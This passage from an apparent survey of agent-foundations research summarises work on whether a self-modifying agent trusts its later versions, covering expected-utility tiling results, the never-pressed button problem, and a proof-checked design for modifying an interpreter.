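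A more theoretical approach replaces proofs with expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify it when given the chance. They show that an agent following a version of updateless decision theory has no strict preference for modifying itself. (In this theory, an agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to in advance.) Their most realistic theorem makes these assumptions:

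- A self-modification changes only one later decision and can't set off further modifications.
- Outcomes depend on what the agent does, and don't depend on whether it modified itself to do it.
- The agent knows which rule will produce its later decisions, but need not know the decisions.
- Each later choice that looks best by itself is also best in combination with the present one.
- The agent expects its later best choice to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can identify now.

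Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes it by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choices. Any error carries over to the conclusion without growing. If the agent learns from the rewards it receives, the average error shrinks to zero.

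Neither result guarantees a press. If an agent is certain that it will press later, it values waiting and pressing equally at every step. It has no wish to change its later decisions, and the theorem doesn't specify how it breaks the tie. Learning is little help when the button's reward is undiscounted, because the agent never receives evidence that it has waited too long. Moving from proof to probability removes the difficulty with Löb's theorem, but results with the reflective oracle and the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues had already shown that the button can remain unpressed even without that difficulty.

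Some researchers are also returning to proofs, now that language models can write them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design in which a program may change the interpreter that runs it if a small, separate checker accepts its proof that existing programs will behave as before. In the paper's example, the checker accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only with the approval of the level above, much as each theory in the finite stack is justified by a stronger one. The checker ensures that old programs keep working, but a system can satisfy that requirement forever without pressing any button.
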